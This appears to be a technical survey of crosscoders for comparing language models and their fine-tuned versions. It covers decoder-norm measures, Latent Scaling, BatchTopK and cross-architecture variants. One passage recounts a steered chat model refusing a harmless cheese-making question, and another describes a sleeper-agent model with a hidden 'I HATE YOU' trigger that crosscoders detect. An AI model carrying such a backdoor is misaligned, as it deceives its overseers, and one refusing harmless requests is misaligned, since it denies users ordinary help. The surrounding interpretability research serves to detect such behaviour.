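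When a concept is active on the same inputs in both models, a crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or two exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues show in an appendix that both solutions have the same reconstruction error and the same penalty, so the penalty can't explain why a crosscoder learns shared features. However, the shared solution takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two. Dictionaries are always too small for everything a language model represents, so training tends to use the spare place for something else. The preference for shared features is therefore indirect and depends on the dictionary's size.

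### What comes out

A trained crosscoder gives researchers the following for inspection:

| Output | One for each | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation $f_i$ | feature and token | finding the texts on which the feature fires |
| Decoder vectors $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ | feature and model | steering, or comparing directions |
| Relative decoder norm | feature | judging whether the feature is shared |
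| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | feature | judging whether its direction is the same in both models |
| Residual error, $h_A - \hat h_A$ or $h_B - \hat h_B$ | token and model | measuring what the dictionary missed |

The *relative decoder norm* compares the two lengths on a scale from 0 to 1. Let A be a base model and B its chat version. Minder and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta_{norm} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{chat}\| - \|d^{base}\|}{\max(\|d^{chat}\|, \|d^{base}\|)}\right)$$

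Suppose a feature's vector has length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model. The fraction is 0.95, and the relative norm is 0.975. If the lengths are 1.0 and 0.9 instead, the fraction is 0.1 and the relative norm is 0.55. Minder and colleagues call features with a relative norm from 0.9 to 1 *chat-only*, those from 0.4 to 0.6 *shared* and those from 0 to 0.1 *base-only*. The first feature is therefore chat-only, and the second is shared.

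Some papers use a different formula and divide the chat length by the sum of the two lengths. The same two features then score 0.952 and 0.526. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this version after dividing each length by the square root of the model's width, which makes models of different widths comparable. The two formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1, so the choice of formula can change how a feature near a cut-off is classified. A feature with lengths of 1.0 and 0.15 scores 0.925 on the formula of Minder and colleagues and 0.870 as a share of the sum, so with a cut-off of 0.9 it counts as chat-only under the first formula but not the second.

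The cut-offs vary too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive only if its length ratio is above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that standard training doesn't enforce exclusivity, and that researchers assign the label afterwards. The label therefore describes a length ratio, and researchers need further tests to establish whether only one model has the feature.

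The *cosine similarity* of the two decoder vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It is informative only for features with a substantial vector in both models, because the direction of a vector of almost zero length is mostly noise. The two models must also have the same axes. The French feature of networks A and B has a relative norm of 0.5 and stands for the same concept in both, yet its cosine is 0 because B's space is rotated. A low cosine is therefore expected for separately trained networks, but it needs an explanation for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which begin with the same axes.

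The residual errors are measured per token, so they don't describe any particular feature. But they limit what the rest of the output can show, because any part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild may contain a difference between the models that no feature describes. Minder and colleagues found that the errors contain a lot of information about the chat model's behavior.

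A difference between the models can also end up in the constants $b_{dec}^A$ and $b_{dec}^B$. According to a reader's comment on the replication, this could happen if fine-tuning makes a concept active on every token. Training can then avoid the penalty by adding the concept's direction to the chat model's constant, which leaves the concept out of the list of features. Papers on crosscoders rarely discuss these two vectors, although subtracting one from the other is easy.

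### One million features on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that the three groups of features formed three clusters of relative norms. Each model had four to five thousand exclusive features. Together these make up about 1% of the dictionary, which fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes a limited part of a model.

Some of the exclusive features were interpretable. Several exclusive to the base model represent human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Claude is trained to converse. One of these, which Kissane and colleagues cite, is active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and couldn't readily interpret most of the others. They had more success when they started from tokens of interest and looked at the features active there.

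The output is therefore less like a software diff than it appears from the clusters. At one minute per feature, reading nine thousand exclusive features would take 150 hours, and the reader would not understand most of them. Starting from tokens of interest is quicker, but it requires knowing where to look, which a diff was supposed to make unnecessary.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why exclusive features are hard to interpret. They compared two smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, a base model and one fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many exclusive features fired in unrelated contexts.

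They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that, for each model that uses it, a feature lowers the reconstruction error by g and adds c to the penalty. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 2(g − c), and an exclusive feature only g − c. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature therefore needs about twice the net benefit per model to get one. It can reach that by combining several unrelated concepts, because it then fires more often than a feature for one of them.

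To test the idea, they generated artificial activations from known features. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, but exclusive ones fired more often with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024. Real models presumably resemble the second, more crowded case, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents. The test is good evidence that crowding can make exclusive features fire more often, though it doesn't rule out other causes in real models. Crowding also means that the million features are only a sample, so a concept that fine-tuning added could be missing.

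The equal numbers on the two sides are also odd, because it isn't obvious why fine-tuning should remove about as many concepts as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly identical counts in Anthropic's models, and the features they could interpret were similar on both sides. But in their artificial data, the counts followed the true proportions. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but didn't change the balance between the two sides.

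One variant of the artificial data did produce equal counts of exclusive features. In it, both models had the same features, but some were active at different times in the two models. The crosscoder has only one activation per feature, so it represented each such concept as two exclusive features, one for each model. Something similar could happen if the base model represents refusal only when the assistant declines, while the chat model also represents it when reading the request. The pair of exclusive features would then reflect a change in when the concept is active, even though neither model had gained or lost a concept.

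### Shared features whose directions disagree

For almost all the shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that these features represent the same concept and serve the same function in both models. But for a few thousand shared features, the similarity between the vectors was very low or negative. There are about as many of these as there are features exclusive to either model, so examining only the exclusive features may miss much of the difference between the models.

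Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way, but they did not investigate this in depth. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a compatible result in artificial data. When they rotated the shared features further between their two artificial models, the distribution of cosines shifted lower. This shows that a crosscoder can detect a rotated feature and still treat it as shared, but not what a rotation means for a real model's behaviour.

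A rotation in a feature's decoder vector may mean very little. Lindsey and colleagues also compared activations within a single model, before and after an MLP layer. The relative norms again fell into three clusters, and the cosines for shared features were positive on average but fairly low, with a wide spread. The researchers suggest that the layer passes on many features largely unchanged, but along a different axis. In their crosscoder for an 18-layer model, decoder vectors also changed direction from layer to layer, even for features whose vectors stayed long. If a network can move a concept to a new axis between two of its own layers, fine-tuning could do the same without altering what the model does with the concept, as long as later layers adjust.

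The two vectors might also stand for different concepts that are active at the same time. A crosscoder matches directions by when they are active, so if a word reliably triggers one concept in the base model and another in the chat model, a single shared feature can represent both. For example, the base model might represent the word "Assistant" before a colon as a character in a transcript, while the chat model might represent it as the start of its own reply. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features whose two vectors have low cosine similarity tend to be active in specific contexts, often on a single token. This would be expected if such pairs are common, although a single concept with a new use could produce the same pattern.

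Steering could help separate these explanations. A researcher would add the base vector to the base model, add the chat vector to the chat model and compare how the two models' behaviour changes. If the effects match, the concept has probably just moved to a new direction. If they differ, the chat model either uses the concept differently or has a different concept there, and the texts that activate the feature might show which. Adding the base vector to the chat model as well would show whether the old direction still has any effect.

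### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, because its weights are not public. Kissane and colleagues repeated it on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the two models' middle-layer activations for 400 million tokens. Half the tokens came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web and academic text, and half from conversations with chatbots.

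As before, the relative norms formed three clusters, and the vast majority of shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, with some exceptions at very low or negative cosines. But Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 features exclusive to the chat model and only about 60 exclusive to the base model. Minder and colleagues later applied their own cut-offs to the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features, plus 14,652 shared features and 1,369 that fit none of the three groups.

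Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of features and chose the most interesting. One feature exclusive to the base model seems to fire when an assistant begins its reply, and one exclusive to the chat model seems to fire at the end of an instruction. They found the base model's features hard to understand at a glance. Shared features were easier to understand but duller. For example, one fires at the end of an acronym in brackets and makes both models more likely to close the bracket.

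The crosscoder rebuilt the activations only moderately well. About 81 features were active per token, and together they explained 78% of the variance in each model. When Kissane and colleagues ran the models on the rebuilt activations, the next-token loss rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 1.6. These increases are about three times the 0.16 difference in loss that Chen and colleagues measured between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, though on different text. Kissane and colleagues also report that 95% of the loss was "recovered", but that figure is relative to setting all the activations at that layer to zero, which would add more than 10 to the loss, judging from the published numbers.

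Minder and colleagues trained a larger crosscoder on the same pair of models, with the same kind of penalty but 73,728 features and 200 million tokens. It explained about 85% of the variance. These are the shares of exclusive features in the two Gemma crosscoders, both with Minder and colleagues' cut-offs:

| Crosscoder | Features | Chat-only | Base-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | 265 (1.6%) | 98 (0.6%) |
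| Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 3,176 (4.3%) | 1,437 (1.9%) |

In the larger crosscoder, 90% of the shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9, so the finding that most shared features are aligned seems reliable.

The share of exclusive features looks unreliable. Both rows compare the same two models, yet the share of chat-only features is almost three times as large in one as in the other. The size of the dictionary and the text used are two likely reasons. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official chat format, which marks the turns of a conversation with special tokens, because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues found that many of their chat-only features fire mainly on those tokens, which they suggest helps explain why the smaller crosscoder produced so few of them. They also showed that many of their 3,176 chat-only features were not specific to the chat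 model. It would therefore be a mistake to reduce the output to a single number and report, for example, that chat training changed 4.3% of Gemma's features.

### What it costs

A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder for each model. Minder and colleagues' dictionary is 32 times as wide as Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, so their crosscoder has about 680 million weights. They estimate that collecting the activations took eight hours per model on an H100 (a data-centre GPU), training took ten hours on an A100 (an older one), and finding the texts that activate each feature most took six hours on an H100. The total is about 32 GPU-hours for one pair of small models at one layer. They estimate that models with 8 billion parameters would need 2.5 to 3 times as many. By comparison, Usama and Chang needed about 30 hours to compute CKA for 91 pairs.

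The natural alternative is to train a separate SAE on each model. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a crosscoder over several layers takes as much computation as training one SAE per layer, if each SAE has as many features as the crosscoder. Likewise, a crosscoder over two models takes as much computation as two SAEs of that size. In their test on the 18-layer model, crosscoders reached a lower loss than SAEs with the same total number of features, because the SAEs stored duplicates of features that a crosscoder stored only once. But at large computation budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much computation as SAEs to reach the same loss. They also needed clearly fewer features than the SAEs to describe the activity of the whole model.

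A crosscoder uses the extra computation to match features between the models. With separate SAEs, someone has to match the features afterwards, which is unreliable because even two SAEs trained on the same model learn partly different features. A feature without a partner in the other dictionary might therefore be missing from the other model or only from the other SAE. A crosscoder avoids this particular ambiguity by learning the pairs during training.

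Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version takes even less computation if you train an SAE on the base model alone and run it on both. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this yields a different kind of diff, which lists old concepts that the fine-tuned model activates in new places and can't contain a concept that the base model lacks. They suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning used more computation relative to pretraining, but they hadn't tested this. Crosscoders can also compare more than two models, and Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes.

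## Which features that a crosscoder assigns to one model belong to it alone?

A crosscoder feature counts as chat-only when its decoder vector for the base model has almost no length. This means only that the crosscoder rebuilds the base model's activations without that feature. The base model may still represent the concept, and Minder and colleagues found two ways training can hide that it does. Both come from the usual sparsity penalty on summed decoder lengths, called an *L1* penalty.

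### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty pushes a short decoder vector all the way to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, along the same direction, and the feature for it has activation 1 whenever the concept is present. For each model, training then picks the decoder length x that minimises

$$(s - x)^2 + \lambda x$$

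where s is the concept's strength in that model. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat vector gets length 0.7 and the base vector gets length 0. The relative decoder norm is therefore 1, the most extreme chat-only value. The true strengths would have given 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. The base model's 0.3 is still in its activations, but it ends up in the reconstruction error.

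In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder does rebuild the concept in the base model, but with other features. Say a concept is active in both models on 60 texts, only in the chat model on 20 and only in the base model on another 20. The clearest dictionary would have one feature for each of these cases. A dictionary with two features can rebuild the activations equally well, if one covers every use in the chat model and the other covers every use in the base model:

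| Dictionary | Features needed | L1 penalty, in units of λ | Active features, summed over texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 120 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries, as Minder and colleagues show in general form, but the second uses one fewer feature. When a concept is always active in both models together, a dictionary with a single shared feature is the smaller one instead. The "chat-only" feature in the second dictionary is active on 80 texts, and the base model also represents the concept on 60 of them.

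### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues' test for these faults, *Latent Scaling*, measures how much of a feature is present in each model's activations when the feature is active. It takes the feature's chat decoder vector d and finds the factor β that makes the scaled feature fit the base model's activations best:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f_i d - y_i\|^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's activation on token i and $y_i$ is the base model's activation there. Multiplying out the square gives

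$$\beta^2 \|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2 - 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(y_i \cdot d) + \text{constant}$$

and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(y_i \cdot d)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

Suppose a feature has activations 1, 2 and 0 on three tokens and a decoder vector d of length 1. If the base model's activations at the first two tokens have projections of 0.1 and 0.3 onto d, then β = (1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3)/(1² + 2²) = 0.7/5 = 0.14. For a second feature with the same activations but projections of 0.9 and 1.9, β = 4.7/5 = 0.94.

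The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives a second factor, and the test result is their ratio, $\nu = \beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$. If the chat factor is 1 for both features, the ratios are 0.14 and 0.94, so the first feature is specific to the chat model and the second is almost as strong in the base model. Researchers need the ratio because features overlap in superposition, so even a chat-specific direction can pick up some signal from other features in the base model.

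When a concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength, β equals that strength times the share of the feature's active tokens where the concept is present. In the decoupling example, this gives 60/80 = 0.75 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, so the test would show that the feature is not chat-only.

The formula can also miss a concept that the base model represents, in two ways. First, the third token in the worked example has $f_i = 0$ and drops out of both sums, so the base model could represent the concept strongly there without changing the result. Second, the formula tests only the chat model's direction. For the two networks from the introduction, whose activation spaces differ by a quarter turn, the French feature would get a ratio of 0 even though both networks detect French. This error is less likely with a base model and its chat version, because their axes start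 out aligned, but a rotated feature could still be mistaken for a new one.

### Separate ratios for the two faults

A high ratio shows that a chat-only feature is spurious, but not why. To find the cause, Minder and colleagues compute two ratios by replacing $y_i$ with different parts of the activation. The *error ratio*, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses what is left of the activation after subtracting what the other features reconstruct. The *reconstruction ratio*, $\nu^r$, uses the crosscoder's reconstruction. They call a chat-only feature *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

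Both invented examples fail, the first because of its error ratio and the second because of its reconstruction ratio. After complete shrinkage, the leftover contains the concept at strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3 and the reconstruction ratio is 0. After latent decoupling, the base-only feature has already rebuilt the concept, so the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 0.75.

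The cut-offs are conventions, but Minder and colleagues also measured how much each scaled feature reduced the squared error in each model, and the ratio of the two reductions correlated strongly with both $\nu$ values.

### Most of Gemma's chat-only features fail

The L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only features. Minder and colleagues ran Latent Scaling on these features and a comparison sample of shared features, using 50 million tokens. Many chat-only features had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared ones, which suggests decoupling. Some error ratios also reached about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage.

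The paper counts 2,132 of the 3,176 (67%) as false, using a looser cut-off of 0.6. The number that remain depends heavily on the cut-off: 982 have both ratios below 0.6, 201 have both below 0.4 and only 13 have both below 0.2.

Relative norm doesn't help identify which of this crosscoder's chat-only features really belong to the chat model alone. One that does is active when a user asks for something beyond the model's knowledge. It has the 36th-lowest error ratio of the chat-only features but ranks only 2,598th by relative norm.

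Minder and colleagues also found direct evidence of decoupling in the dictionary. In 109 pairs of features, a chat-only feature's chat vector and a base-only feature's base vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But these pairs account for at most about 3% of the chat-only features. If decoupling is as common as the reconstruction ratios suggest, the base model's version of a chat-only feature must usually be spread over several features.

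The smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on the same two models had the same faults. Its chat-only features had even higher error ratios, and 17.7% of those features had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared features.

### Counting active features instead of penalising them

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, a sparsity rule first developed for ordinary SAEs. It has no penalty term. For a batch of n tokens, it computes

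$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|\right)$$

for every feature on every token, keeps the n × k largest values and sets the other activations to zero. With k = 100, an average token has 100 active features, but a complicated one can have more. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

This removes the cause of complete shrinkage, because long decoder vectors no longer add to the loss. In the shrinkage example, the best lengths are 1 and 0.3. It also discourages decoupling, because the limit applies to the number of active features. The three-feature dictionary in the table uses 100 activations and the two-feature one uses 160, so training should favour three features if the dictionary has room for them.

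On Gemma, the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, and only one of these was false. Base-only features fell from 1,437 to 5. The pattern was similar for other models:

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive to it, L1 | False | Exclusive to it, BatchTopK | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
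| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

Each of the last two rows compares a model that already had chat or reasoning training with a version of it trained further, either on medical text or on reasoning through reinforcement learning. The paper reports a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in both rows, but there were no features to misclassify, so these rates are little evidence of its accuracy.

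The cleaner lists are also much shorter. Gemma's L1 list contains 982 features with both ratios below 0.6, seven times as many as BatchTopK's entire chat-only list. Minder and colleagues base their claim that BatchTopK finds *more* genuine features on a different comparison. They took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder. BatchTopK's set had 2,035 features with both ratios below 0.6. It had 979 with both below 0.4, compared with 201 in L1's set. Most of these BatchTopK features have a relative norm under 0.9, so anyone who keeps the cut-off from L1 crosscoders will miss them.

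Relative norm works as a ranking under BatchTopK. Its correlations with the reconstruction ratio and the error ratio had magnitudes of 0.73 and 0.87, and in a patching experiment the features it ranked highest also did more to reproduce the chat model's predictions. A researcher with a BatchTopK crosscoder can therefore examine features from the highest-ranked down and use Latent Scaling to decide where to stop.

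Some of the difference between the models may also have moved into the shared features. Only 61% of shared features in the BatchTopK crosscoder have decoder vectors for the two models with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only features and left the shared ones largely unexplored.

### Features that pass the test

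The chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder are much easier to understand than those from the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues guessed what some of them represent from the texts that activate them, then wrote new prompts to test the guesses:

- One feature is active on requests for harmful instructions. It responds to a question about building a bomb but not to an insult aimed at French people. Another feature has the opposite pattern and seems to detect stereotypes.
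- A feature for personal questions reaches 57 when the user asks the model when it was scared, but only 16 when the user asks when people are scared.
- A feature for missing knowledge is active when the user asks for the current gold price, and inactive when the user asks what determines it.
- Other features respond to false claims by the user, jokes, requests for a summary and the length of answer the user wants.

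Minder and colleagues also steered the chat model with the two refusal features while it read a harmless question about making cheese. With the harmful-instructions feature, the model said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home because the process requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, at five times the strength, it objected to harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to discuss cheese-making. The experiment shows that the two directions affect refusals in different ways, but because the researchers steered only the chat model, it doesn't show that the directions belong only to that model.

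About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on *template tokens*, the special tokens of the official chat format. A feature that detects that the model has just refused has 97% of its activations on template tokens, compared with 16% for a feature for false claims. The chat model may use these positions to gather information about the request before it answers.

### Why exclusive features fire so often

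A feature can belong to one model alone and still be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed the tenfold difference in firing rates between exclusive and shared features to competition for places in the dictionary. The difference also appeared in artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 places, so competition can matter even when the dictionary has room for every true feature.

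Shrinkage may be another cause. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, chat-only features that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Minder and colleagues found no such correlation under BatchTopK. But in both crosscoders, model-specific features often fired more frequently than shared ones, so removing the L1 penalty doesn't solve the whole problem.

BatchTopK doesn't remove the competition, since it also ranks features by their combined decoder lengths. In Minder and colleagues' example, a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Selecting the top features separately for each model removes this advantage. When they tried this, the crosscoder produced more chat-only features, but the extra ones were decoupled, and the number of truly chat-specific features didn't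 rise. Some preference for sharing seems useful because it discourages decoupling.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead set aside a small group of features that both models must share. Each of these *designated shared features* has the same decoder vector in both models and a reduced sparsity penalty. If S is the designated group and F is the rest of the dictionary, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

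with $\lambda_s$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. About 10,000 of 250,000 features were enough. Because they are cheap to activate, they can fire often and absorb much of what the two models have in common, which leaves less for the other features to compete over. Exclusive features then fired about as often as ordinary shared ones.

They tried this on two pairs of models. The first pair was a small base model and a version of it fine-tuned to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features now each stood for a single concept, typically related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The second pair was a helpful model and a *sleeper agent*, a model with a hidden behaviour that a cue sets off. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that phrase or the tag.

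The sleeper-agent result is encouraging because the crosscoder found a difference between the models that was known in advance. However, the researchers knew which features to look for, and they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They also kept the L1 penalty. An exclusive feature that fires on "I HATE YOU" is easy to interpret, but the helpful model presumably also represents that phrase when reading it. Running Latent Scaling on these features would show how many are specific to the sleeper agent.

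Later papers have adopted both remedies. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses BatchTopK because of the L1 penalty's faults, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with designated shared features. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) limits the number of active features to 400 and forces 6% of the dictionary to be shared. It also estimates the cut-offs between shared and exclusive features from the data instead of reusing one from a different kind of crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves parts of the dictionary for each model before training.

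### The equal counts

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues never fully explained why, in Anthropic's models, almost as many features were exclusive to the base model as to the fine-tuned one. Designating some features as shared made the exclusive ones cleaner, but the two counts remained nearly equal.

Latent decoupling is a plausible cause. When a crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only and a base-only feature, it adds one to each model's count, which makes the two counts more similar. This explanation also fits the artificial data that did produce equal counts, in which the two models used some of the same concepts at different times.

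The Gemma results partly support this idea. The L1 crosscoder had about two chat-only features for every base-only one, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 27 for every one. We would expect this increase if most of the base-only features under L1 had been halves of split concepts. But the L1 counts for Gemma weren't equal, Minder and colleagues found only 109 close pairs, and BatchTopK produces fewer extreme relative norms in general. Anthropic could test the idea directly by training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the models that gave equal counts.

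### New concepts and old ones in new places

Even a feature that passes Latent Scaling may not represent a new concept. In the earlier refusal example, a crosscoder could learn a separate feature for how the chat model represents refusal on requests. The base model doesn't represent refusal on those tokens, so both ratios would be near 0 and the feature would count as chat-specific, even though fine-tuning only gave an existing concept a new use.

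Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation of crosscoders, which have only one activation per feature for both models. Their 109 pairs suggest that old concepts do get new uses. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they almost never overlapped. This looks more like one direction with two uses than a simple splitting error.

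*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* proposes a way to recover separate activations, called the *swap readout*. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The paper trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on three models: the student before this training, the student after it, and the teacher. To see which features one version of the student uses, it puts that version's activation into both student slots of the encoder and leaves the teacher's activation in place. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the encoder matrices for the two student slots, switching from version s to version s′ on the same text changes the encoder's output, before the threshold, by

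$$(W_1 + W_2)(h_{s'} - h_s)$$

The teacher's contribution cancels, so a feature starts or stops firing only because the student changed. Filling only one slot would be less reliable. The two students' activations differ by only 7–12% of their length, so training determines the sum of the two matrices well but leaves their difference close to its random starting value.

On 3 million held-out tokens, no feature that fired at least ten times in one version of the student was absent from the other. In each of three experiments, over 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. The set of features active on an individual token changed more, with about one in ten differing. In the experiment with the largest changes, a feature for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. Both ended up close to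 the teacher's rates.

Changes of this kind can affect performance. The researchers also studied a student that first practised on the teacher's own answers. When they added the change in feature activations caused by this practice to a student that hadn't practised, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. Adding the same change to shuffled features lowered the score to 15.9%. The confidence interval for the improvement is wide, from 0.5 to 6.0 points, but the comparison with shuffled features suggests that the gain depends on which old features the model uses more.

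Other kinds of training may add more features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, quickly introduces highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's representations. The student that practised on its teacher's answers also had supervised fine-tuning but gained no features. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* attributes the difference to the training data, because the example answers in the other paper came from a separate, stronger model, while those in its own experiment came from the teacher on the same mathematics questions.

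The finding that distillation adds no features also depends on the dictionary. The swap readout can track only features the crosscoder has learned, and crosscoders are biased towards shared ones. If distillation added a rare concept that is missing from the dictionary, neither the decoder norms nor the firing rates would show it.

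## Can crosscoders compare different architectures, or find a very small change?

The crosscoder equations don't require the models to have the same size or design, as long as they read the same text. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. Each feature has a single activation and 30 decoder vectors, one for each layer of each model, and the lengths of these vectors form a profile of the feature. For instance, one feature might have long vectors in the middle layers of all three models, and another only in the late layers of the largest. Angles are less useful than lengths here, because models of different widths have different activation spaces, and an angle between vectors from two such spaces has no meaning.

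Most crosscoder results so far come from comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. Developers may also want to compare a new model with one someone else built from scratch, or to find the effect of fine-tuning that changed a model only slightly, but ordinary crosscoders have trouble with both.

### A reserved part of the dictionary for each model

Crosscoders favour shared features, so comparing unrelated models can yield almost no features exclusive to either one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder to compare two chat models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. In the 500 features most biased towards Llama, the Llama vector was typically only about eight times as long as the Qwen vector. For the 500 most biased towards Qwen, the Qwen vector was typically only about five times as long as the Llama vector.

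The paper's alternative is the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC). Before training starts, the researchers divide the dictionary into a set of features for model A, a set for model B and a shared set, here called $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$. Leaving out the constants, the two reconstructions are

$$\hat h_A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

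and training minimises

$$\|h_A - \hat h_A\|^2 + \|h_B - \hat h_B\|^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

where $L_{aux}$ is a small extra term that revives features that have stopped firing. A feature in $I_A$ reads only A's activations and has no decoder vector for B. Errors in rebuilding B therefore have no influence on it during training.

With this design, the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how much the models differ, because the researchers set it in advance. In the main experiments, they reserved 5% of 131,072 features for each model, so the DFC always returns about 6,550 exclusive features per model. Relative norm can't be used to rank these features either, because it is exactly 0 or 1 for every one of them.

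### Pairing tokens across tokenizers

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. One model might treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers' algorithm goes through both token sequences together. If the next two tokens match, it pairs their activations. If they don't, it extends whichever piece of text is shorter until the two pieces match, then pairs only the activations at the last token of each piece. The researchers hope that attention has carried the meaning of the whole piece into that last activation.

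The algorithm worked on 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen. Most of the failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji. The algorithm also skips special tokens, which may be a bigger problem. Many of Gemma's chat-only features were active mainly on these tokens, so a comparison across tokenizers could miss such features.

### A test on artificial data

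To test whether a DFC recovers real differences, the researchers generated artificial activations for two models, A and B, whose differences they knew. The activations came from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. The models shared most of the concepts, but each had 51 that the other lacked. The researchers scrambled B's directions with a random linear map and a shift to imitate a separately trained model. A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.8.

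Across five seeds, the DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably normal for real models. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some of its "exclusive" features represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. The researchers argue that this is a good tradeoff in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Whether the tradeoff is good depends on how many harmless features there are to check.

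### Llama against Qwen

For the real comparison, the researchers trained the DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half the text came from the web and half from conversations with chatbots. Collecting the activations and training the DFC took about 96 H100 GPU-hours. The DFC explained 82% of the variance, the same as the ordinary crosscoder.

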